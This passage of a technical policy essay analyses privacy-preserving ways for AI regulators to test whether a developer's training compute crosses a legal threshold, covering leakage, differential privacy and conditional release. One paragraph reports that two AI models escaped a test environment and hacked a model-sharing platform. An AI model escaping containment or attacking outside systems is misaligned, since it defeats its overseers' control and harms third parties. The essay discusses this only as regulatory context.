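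Suppose the regulator runs one compute check on all three operators and another on A and B alone. The totals are 102 and 77, so the checks return 1 and 0, and the regulator learns that C supplied at least one unit. Even that could be sensitive if the developer hadn't disclosed that it buys from C. If the regulator can also change the threshold T, two binary searches find both totals in 34 checks, and subtracting gives C's 25 units. Two searches on totals one week apart would give that week's use in the same way.

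### How much one answer gives away

Entropy measures how much an observer expects to learn from an answer, in bits. If the observer thinks beforehand that the developer has a probability p of being over the threshold, the entropy of the threshold bit is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A check reveals one bit on average if a developer is equally likely to cross the threshold or not, and about 0.29 bits if the probability p of crossing is 5%. In the 5% case, a 0 reveals only 0.07 bits because the observer expected it. A 1, which means the developer crossed the threshold, reveals 4.3 bits, as much as narrowing twenty equally likely possibilities down to one.

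How much a check reveals also depends on what the observer already believes. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) uses probability distributions to represent each group's beliefs about the other parties' inputs, and assumes that these beliefs are public. A competitor that had tracked chip deliveries might put the probability of a crossing at 50%, so it would learn a whole bit from a check that gave everyone else 0.29 bits. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) uses a stricter measure, min-entropy, which depends on the chance that an attacker's single best guess is right. A designer worried about one operator's figure should use this measure, because a low average leak can include a case where someone learns the figure exactly.

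Repeated checks on a cumulative total reveal information slowly. If a developer has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold in each quarter, four quarterly checks reveal about 1.06 bits. A year of weekly checks can reveal at most about 5.7 bits, because the result can change in any of the 52 weeks or not at all, which gives 53 possible histories. A cap on each fortnight's compute, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal, has no such limit because every fortnight has its own total. With a 5% chance of crossing in each fortnight, 26 independent checks reveal about 7.4 bits a year, and further checks keep adding more.

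### Fixing the threshold and rationing the checks

Fixing the threshold T in advance prevents the regulator from finding a developer's total compute by binary search. But the regulator then can't look for developers just below T, or lower T when it suspects a developer of understating its compute use.

Fixing T doesn't prevent the search if an operator helps the regulator. If A entered 31 instead of 41, the check would in effect test whether the true total was above 110. A could carry out the whole search by changing its input in each rerun. The signed commitments described earlier prevent this if the operators make them once per period and every rerun must use the same ones.

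Limiting the number of checks helps against all four inferences. For a cumulative total, the checks can also stop for good after the first 1, since every later answer would also be 1. The threshold still needs to be fixed, because a regulator that could choose T could start above any plausible total and lower T a little each time until it received a 1. That would show the total to within one step.

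A regulator that becomes suspicious may want an extra check, and someone has to decide whether to allow it. Refusing only when the answer would reveal too much can reveal the answer anyway. Mardziel and colleagues give the example of a secret number from 0 to 9 whose owner doesn't want anyone to be more than 20% sure of its value. Someone asks whether it is at least 7. A no leaves seven candidates, which is acceptable, but a yes leaves three, which is too few. If the owner refused only when the answer was yes, a refusal would mean yes, so the owner has to refuse the question whatever the number is. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, raise the same objection to query auditing, in which a system examines past answers before releasing a new one. They add that detecting dangerous combinations of questions can be computationally infeasible.

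Mardziel and colleagues propose a secure computation that estimates how much each party would learn from the answer and withholds it only from those that would learn too much. They assume that the secrets don't change between computations and that nobody colludes, but a developer's compute total grows and operators may collude. For the compute check, a limit that depends only on public facts, such as four checks a year on fixed dates, is simpler, and a refusal under it reveals nothing about the total.

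Checking quarterly can delay the answer by up to 13 weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's two-week deadline for notification, though the deadline binds the developer whether or not anyone runs a check. If only the regulator receives the bit, as in the ideal functionality described earlier, the operators can't see whether the answer fits their own records.

### Adding noise to the test

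Differential privacy limits what any series of answers can reveal. It requires a random process in which adding or removing one protected item changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, explain a method that suits threshold tests. Its simplest version, AboveThreshold, works as follows.

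1. At the start, the servers add a random number to T and keep the result secret.
2. At each check, they add a new random number to the total.
3. If the noisy total is below the noisy threshold, they output 0 and continue with the next check.
4. Otherwise they output 1 and stop for good.

The noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one protected item can change the total. If the aim is to hide a single unit of 10^24 FLOP with ε = 1, the formulas in *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) give noise that averages 2 units in size on the threshold and 4 units on each total.

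The servers can output any number of 0s without further privacy loss. If every total had been one unit higher, they would have given the same series of 0s with the noise on the threshold also one unit higher, and that noise value is almost as likely. Only the 1s use up the privacy budget (the total allowance of ε), and a cumulative check needs only a single 1.

The noise can cause wrong answers when the total is near T. The table gives the chance that a single noisy test outputs 1, with ε = 1 and T = 100. The last column shows how that chance changes when the noise must hide a whole week's use, 3 units, instead of one unit.

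| True total | Correct bit | Chance of a 1, hiding 1 unit | Chance of a 1, hiding 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 90 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 102 | 1 | 66% | 56% |
| 110 | 1 | 95% | 74% |
| 130 | 1 | 99.96% | 95% |

In the running example, the check would give the wrong answer about a third of the time even with only enough noise to hide one unit. Hiding an operator's whole contribution of up to 76 units would require noise averaging about 300 units on each total, three times the threshold. Differential privacy works well when each person is a small part of a large database, but a developer may have only three suppliers.

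*Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* also bounds the error over a series of m checks. If every total is at least α units from T, the chance of any wrong answer is at most 2m × e^(−αε/8) when hiding one unit. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a margin of 41 units for four checks and 61 units for 52 checks. The bound is cautious, but the margin it requires grows slowly as checks are added.

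Designers can reduce the noise somewhat. *Instance-Specific Asymmetric Sensitivity in Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a version that draws its noise from an exponential distribution and is more accurate at the same level of privacy. This version is even more accurate when a change in the data moves every total in the same direction. Cumulative compute has this property, because an extra unit in March raises every later total.

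Small changes to the method can remove its privacy protection. Lyu and colleagues compared five earlier versions with their own and found that only one of the five was as private as claimed. One of the others added no noise to the values it tested, and two set no limit on the number of 1s. Another released the noisy value it had just compared with the threshold. To publish a rough total alongside the 1, a designer has to draw new noise for it and use more of the privacy budget.

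Rerunning a noisy test on the same total also weakens its privacy protection because, as Dwork points out, an observer can average out the fresh noise. If the servers ran a hundred independent tests on the example, about 66 would give a 1, which would suggest a total of about 102. The privacy losses from separate series also add up. Five yearly series on the same training run, each with ε = 1, amount to ε = 5, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7.

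According to *Differentially Private Selection from Secure Distributed Computing* (2023), servers can in principle run any differentially private mechanism inside a secure computation. The general approach is still impractical for very large tasks, but a single noisy comparison is a small one. The servers would have to draw the noise jointly, since a server that knew the noise could correct for it. *DStress* is a precedent for keeping data with its owners while limiting what each can learn about the others' data. It was tested on systemic risk in financial networks, where each participant knows only a small part of the network.

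Noisy tests are poorly suited to deciding whether a particular developer has crossed a legal threshold. A developer at 90 units with a 5% chance of a false alarm could reasonably object to duties triggered by one. They are better suited to screening thousands of customers daily, when most are far below the threshold and a result of 1 only leads to further questions.

### What the protocol can enforce

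Each measure has a part that the servers or operators can enforce and a part that depends on law or contract.

| Measure | Enforced in the protocol | Left to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Servers refuse to run with any other T | Who may change T, and when |
| Limited checks | Servers or operators refuse extra runs | No second set of servers doing the same check |
| Fixed calendar | Servers refuse early runs | What happens in an emergency |
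| Bit to the regulator alone | Output shares go only to the regulator | What the regulator publishes or passes on |
| Noisy test | Servers draw the noise and stop after a 1 | The values of ε and the sensitivity |

Whether an operator can stop extra checks by refusing to take part depends on the design. If the limit is four checks a year and the operators send new shares for each one, any operator can block a fifth. If the servers keep a running total in shares, as in the monitoring design by Karimi and colleagues, they can test it again without asking the operators. Enough colluding servers could then run a binary search for the total unnoticed. With function secret sharing, an honest dealer can enforce the limit by issuing only four keys per developer per year, since honest servers won't reuse a key.

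No protocol can stop two regulators from comparing answers. If a European check shows that the total crosses 10^25 FLOP and a Californian check shows that it doesn't cross 10^26, the regulators can infer that it lies between the two thresholds. That may be acceptable, and a regulator might want to release such a range on purpose, but the operators should know this before they join either check.

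## What the regulator gives up, and releases between a bit and a total

A regulator with only the threshold bit can act on a crossing, but it can't judge how reliable the answer is, anticipate the next crossing or compare the total with other evidence. Releases between a bit and a total restore some of these abilities, but each exposes more of what the developer and the operators want to hide.

### What a total is good for

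In the running example, the total is 102 units against a threshold of 100. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a total of 102 is weak evidence of a crossing, while a total of 500 would be conclusive. Both totals give a threshold bit of 1, so the regulator wouldn't know which developer to ask for better measurements. The bit also hides how far a developer is below the threshold. At 3 units a week, a developer at 98 units will cross within a week and one at 20 units will take 27 weeks, but the bit is 0 for both.

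A series of totals shows growth. Quarterly checks on a developer using 3 units a week would give cumulative totals of 39, 78 and 117 units, but threshold bits of 0, 0 and 1. AI companies have started to publish trends for another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's curve, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released a similar one a month earlier. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on such measures and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company that can see how fast it is approaching a limit can prepare for it.

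Totals can also reveal clustering just below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that the law creates a "regulatory cliff" that would tempt companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that of fifty developers, fifteen stop between 90 and 100 units and only one stops between 100 and 110. A regulator with the totals would see the cluster and could ask those fifteen why they stopped. Economists study responses to tax thresholds similarly, by counting people who report incomes just below them.

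With a total, the regulator can also check a developer's claim against its chips and electricity use. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 102 units keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for about 239 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that takes about 80 gigawatt-hours. Suppose a developer reports 30 units, which should take about 24 gigawatt-hours, but the power records for those chips show 80. There may be an innocent explanation, such as customers using the same chips, but the regulator would know to ask. A threshold bit of 0 is consistent with any electricity use up to about 79 gigawatt-hours, so the regulator would hardly notice the gap.

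Lawmakers also need totals to decide where the threshold should be. SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence for future rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. If comparisons against a fixed threshold returned mostly 0s for years, lawmakers still would not know whether a threshold half as high would have covered two more companies or twenty.

The last use is in setting penalties. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine. The date on which the bit changed gives a rough duration, but the bit is the same for a developer at 101 units and one at 500. How much this matters depends on how the law defines the penalty. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a proposal for penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise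 with repeated violations. A regulator could calculate those penalties from company accounts and a count of past violations, without knowing the compute total.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Four days earlier, in the remarks EconoTimes reported, David Sacks had argued against a threshold of 10^25 and put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

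The two statements may both be true. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Outsiders can't check, because AI companies usually keep these figures secret.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see its competitors' figures. Sacks expects the burden to fall on smaller companies, which have less money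 to spend on compliance.

Suppose California had received a threshold bit at 10^26 for every model in 2026. The bit would have been 0 for most Claude models. Since some of them were among the most capable in the world, the state would have learned that its threshold was missing important models, which is McCandlish's main point. But the bits would not have helped anyone choose a new threshold, because a model at 9 × 10^25 and one at 10^24 both give 0. The state also couldn't have distinguished a developer that trains efficiently from one that deliberately stops just below the threshold.

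Another part of the argument needs only one bit per model. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had kept the incident outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which is a different test from the compute threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the models' stage of development mattered. If both models' bits were 1, meaning that they crossed the compute threshold, then that threshold can't explain why the incident fell outside regulation.

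McCandlish also argued that compute is a poorer guide to capability than people assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a training run. If he is right, the total is less useful than it looks, so a regulator loses less by receiving only a single bit.

### Publishing more than a total

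Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 would release far more detail than a threshold bit. As well as the cap described earlier, it would have companies publish a breakdown of their compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also produces training data. Each report would include an estimate of its error and descriptions of about thirty projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute.

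Unlike a bit or a total, the random sample gives outsiders something to dispute. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat their basic method, but extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The weak points include undeclared compute that a company rents elsewhere and capabilities work that it labels as something else. A comparison protocol among cloud operators could help with the rented compute, but not with the mislabeled work.

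The categories are hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, and they note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. Under that definition a rule would need only one sum, which suits a comparison protocol.

Such a protocol can also check a cap on a share of compute. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes a December 2026 bill that would limit the share of computing power that the largest companies devote to AI that improves itself. If the cap were 20%, the servers could multiply the restricted compute by five and test whether the result exceeds the total, which takes one ordinary comparison. A company with 30 restricted units out of 120 would exceed the cap,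 since 150 is greater than 120. But the bill would have a state office adjust the caps every quarter, and the office would have little information to base those changes on if it had only ever seen one-bit results.

### The case for knowing less

A regulator that never holds compute totals can't leak them. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used the unpublished results to make more than $4 million. A database of compute totals would be a similar target, because competitors could use it to estimate model sizes. Courts and legislators also can't order a regulator to hand over totals it doesn't have, though they could still seek them from the operators.

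A total can also serve purposes its suppliers never agreed to. Officials who work on export controls, competition policy or taxation might later request totals that an office collected for a safety rule, but they would have little use for a threshold bit.

Companies may also join more readily. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough statement about Anthropic's compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A startup far below the threshold could prove that it is below with an output of 0 and reveal almost nothing else. This argument is strongest for voluntary schemes. Willingness matters less where the law compels companies to take part, though a company that fears disclosure will still fight the law harder.

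Researchers on financial supervision have studied this trade-off for longer. In 2012, Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that financial firms use secure computation to share measures of risk without revealing their positions, which the firms regard as trade secrets. Their example combined the real-estate loans of three large American banks, producing the total over time while hiding each bank's figures. The researchers chose to release sums because financial danger often comes from how fast a whole market is growing, and a threshold bit would hide that growth until it was too late.

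Mark Flood, Jonathan Katz, Stephen Ong and Adam Smith took up the same conflict in 2013. Publishing what supervisors know helps investors judge a bank, while keeping it confidential protects the bank's business and encourages it to be frank. They argued that cryptography gives supervisors options between disclosing a figure and withholding it, and that supervisors can choose a different option for each audience. A compute regulator could likewise learn which band the total falls in and publish only whether it crosses the threshold.

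The analogy is limited because bank examiners can read a bank's books, and confidentiality mostly means keeping them from everyone else. A threshold-only check on compute also hides the figure from the supervisor, which makes it much closer to arms control.

### Plutonium and a green light

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. The inspectors weren't allowed to learn the exact mass or isotopic composition, because these could reveal secrets of warhead design. The solution was an information barrier, a shielded box that contains the detectors and a computer and displays only a green or red light.

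A mass test inside such a box works like this.

1. A neutron counter estimates the mass of plutonium-240, the isotope that emits most of the neutrons.
2. A gamma-ray detector measures what fraction of the plutonium is plutonium-240.
3. The computer divides the mass by the fraction. If the container holds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the fraction is 6%, the total is 2.5 kilograms.
4. The computer compares the total with the agreed threshold and turns on a light.

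In 2009, Russian scientists demonstrated to American colleagues an instrument that showed a green light if a container held more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Five hundred green lights would prove that the containers together held more than a tonne, without revealing the mass in any of them. A regulator could likewise add up threshold bits for many models to get a minimum for the industry's total compute.

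The hard part was authentication, or convincing the inspectors that the light depends on a real measurement. The host country also has to be sure that the box doesn't leak secrets, so each side wants to be the last to examine it. The inspectors can't take a box home after it has measured a warhead, because it might contain classified data. They can ask for several identical boxes, use one chosen at random and take another apart. They can also test the box on unclassified samples above and below the threshold, but a hidden switch could still make it behave differently with the real object. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a measuring system around a processor from the 1970s, because its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use that nobody had thought of yet.

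The three parties never brought an inspection agreement into force, so no inspector has relied on such a light under that scheme. A compute check is easier to authenticate in one respect, because servers can verify authentication tags on hidden numbers during every run, which no plutonium detector can do. Random duplicates correspond to cut-and-choose for garbled circuits. The inputs to a compute check are harder to trust, because a secure comparison accepts whatever number an operator enters, while a detector measures the object in front of it.

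### Bands and counts

The simplest way to release more than a bit is to test several thresholds. Suppose the servers compare the total with 10, 30, 100 and 300 units. The regulator receives four bits, but only five combinations are possible, so it learns which of five bands contains the total. In the running example, that band is 101 to 300 units.

Each band is about three times as wide as the one below it, which suits estimates with a 30% margin of error. In the dispute over McCandlish's figures, these bands would have distinguished a model just under 10^26 FLOP from one that used much less. A narrow band between 91 and 100 units would be better for finding clusters, but it would be weak evidence about any one developer because it is narrower than the margin of error.

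Extra thresholds cost little in any of the three methods, and none adds a round.

- **Bit decomposition:** the servers can reuse the same masked number. In the main example they opened c = 75 to test a threshold of 100. To test a threshold of 10, each server subtracts 90 from 75, which wraps around to 241. The subtraction reveals nothing because both thresholds are public. The servers then compute a new borrow from 241 and the hidden digits of r. With 32 digits, this adds at most about 4,100 bytes, the traffic of a complete second comparison.
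- **Garbled circuit:** the evaluator's input doesn't depend on the threshold, so it needs no more oblivious transfers. The garbler adds another carry circuit of 992 bytes, labels for its new input and a way to decode the result, for a total of 1,552 bytes.
- **Function secret sharing:** in the interval method described earlier, the dealer adds four bytes to each server's key.

Bands expose more when the checks repeat, because the regulator learns when the total crosses each edge. Two crossing dates are enough to estimate how fast a developer uses compute. Every operator should therefore know the edges before the first check, just as it should know T.

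The servers could also release a count across developers instead of bands for each one. If they hold shares of fifty developers' threshold bits, they can add the bits and reveal only that, for example, seven developers are above the threshold. With ordinary additive shares, the addition takes no further messages. In a garbled circuit, it takes 47 more AND gates, or about 1,500 bytes.

The servers could inform the argument between Anthropic and Sacks by counting the models above 10^25 and those above 10^26. The difference would be the number of models that only the lower threshold would cover. Adding bits for company size would show how many of those models came from small developers. Legislators would get evidence for choosing T without learning any company's total. Counts protect companies less when few take part. For example, a count of five among five companies reveals every company's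 bit.

### Releasing the total only above the line

Under conditional release, the servers disclose the total only if the threshold bit is 1. In the running example the regulator would receive 102, while for a developer at 60 units it would receive only a 0. This resembles the EU's notification rule, under which only companies above the threshold report a figure. An honest company would lose little privacy, and the regulator would gain an independent figure to check against the company's own.

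To release the total only when the threshold bit is 1, the servers multiply that bit by D = T − S, where S is the total. If the bit is 1, the regulator receives D and subtracts it from T to get S. If the bit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the total was.

In bit decomposition, this takes one more multiplication and one more round. A garbled circuit already computes every digit of D, since the lower digits need only free XOR gates. The garbler adds 31 AND gates that combine each lower digit with the top one. These gates and the data for decoding 31 more outputs add about 2,500 bytes.

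With function secret sharing, the dealer makes keys whose outputs are shares of both the bit and the bit times r. Each server multiplies its first output by the public number c and subtracts its second. The results are shares of D, which in the example is 75 × 1 − 77 × 1 = −2. The longer outputs add about 520 bytes to the two keys and require no extra round.

Two servers that use a garbled circuit could release the total only if the answer is 1, with about 20 bytes. If server 1 holds 156 and server 2 holds 202, the total is 102 modulo 256. Server 2 sends the regulator its 202, and server 1 sends its 156 encrypted under the output label for 1, so the regulator can decrypt it only if the answer is 1. But the regulator would then hold server 2's share in every check, so it could learn any total by colluding with server 1. The 2,500-byte version doesn't have this weakness, and the extra traffic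 is trivial.

Apple designed a conditional release on a much larger scale. In August 2021, it announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to iCloud. A phone would attach to each photo an encrypted voucher containing a share of a key for that account. Apple could extract the share only if the photo matched an image on a list. It would need about 30 matches to rebuild the key and view low-resolution copies of the matching photos, which its staff would then review. Phones would also send dummy vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold.

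Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, and the same system would then find political material. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. Critics doubted Apple's ability to keep the condition fixed under pressure more than they doubted the cryptography.

The same doubt applies to a compute check, where the condition is the threshold T. A regulator who lowered T to 50 would learn one more bit about a developer in an ordinary check, but under conditional release it would learn the exact total of every developer above 50 in a single step. The servers therefore need a stronger guarantee that T stays fixed, such as a rule that only legislation can change it.

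An operator can also trigger a release by overstating its figure. Suppose A, B and C supplied 29, 36 and 25 units, a total of 90. If A enters 40 instead of 29, the sum is 101 and the regulator receives it. If A then admits to the 11 extra units, the regulator knows that the true total is 90. An auditor could catch A later by comparing its signed commitment with its billing records, but the regulator would already have the total.

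### A total that only a court can open

The servers can also preserve the total in case of a dispute. The regulator receives only the threshold bit, and each server encrypts its share of S so that only a court can read it. In the main example, the three servers would encrypt 97, 141 and 120. In a dispute, the court would decrypt these shares and add them to get 102 after wrapping.

This works whichever comparison method the servers use, because they already hold shares of S. Each sealed share adds about 50 bytes and no extra round. If the operators run a multiparty garbled circuit themselves, they have no such shares, and sealing their inputs would let the court see each operator's figure. To prevent this, they can first agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 50, 60 and −110. Each operator adds one of these to its figure before sealing it, so A seals 91, B seals 96 and C seals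 −85, which still add up to 102.

The signed commitments described earlier also let an auditor settle a dispute, but only if the operators cooperate. With sealed shares, an operator that has gone out of business or refuses to help can't block the court. A sealed archive also lets lawmakers later request evidence about the threshold, if the law allows a court to release statistics.

The sealed numbers could turn out to be worthless. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and each call would carry a data field that let investigators with a warrant find the right key. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge this field and make calls that investigators couldn't decrypt, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A dishonest server could similarly seal a random number and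 remain undetected for years. To test for this, the court can open the sealed shares of some of the planted runs described earlier, which use made-up figures, so any server that sealed the wrong number risks exposure.

The other danger is that someone could obtain both the court's key and the archive, and so read every total on file. The designer can split the key between the court and another body, delete old shares on a fixed schedule, and choose encryption that should stay secure for as long as the archive exists.

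| Release | What the regulator learns if S = 102 | If S = 60 | Main added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold bit | More than 100 | At most 100 | None |
| Four thresholds | 101 to 300 | 31 to 100 | The date of each crossing, and so the rate of use |
| Count over fifty developers | One of seven above 100, without names | One of 43 at or below 100, without names | Individual bits, if few developers take part |
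| Conditional release | 102 | At most 100 | The exact total, if someone lowers T or overstates an input |
| Sealed total | More than 100, and 102 if a court agrees | At most 100, and 60 if a court agrees | Every stored total, if someone steals the key and the archive |
| Total | 102 | 60 | Every total, to the regulator and anyone who hacks or subpoenas it |

A designer can combine these releases, for example by giving the regulator a bit for each developer and a count for the industry while a court holds the totals. But combined releases can reveal more than each does separately. If the servers published the sum of five developers' totals, and conditional release had already exposed four of them, the regulator could subtract those four from the sum to get the fifth, even if that developer was far below the threshold.
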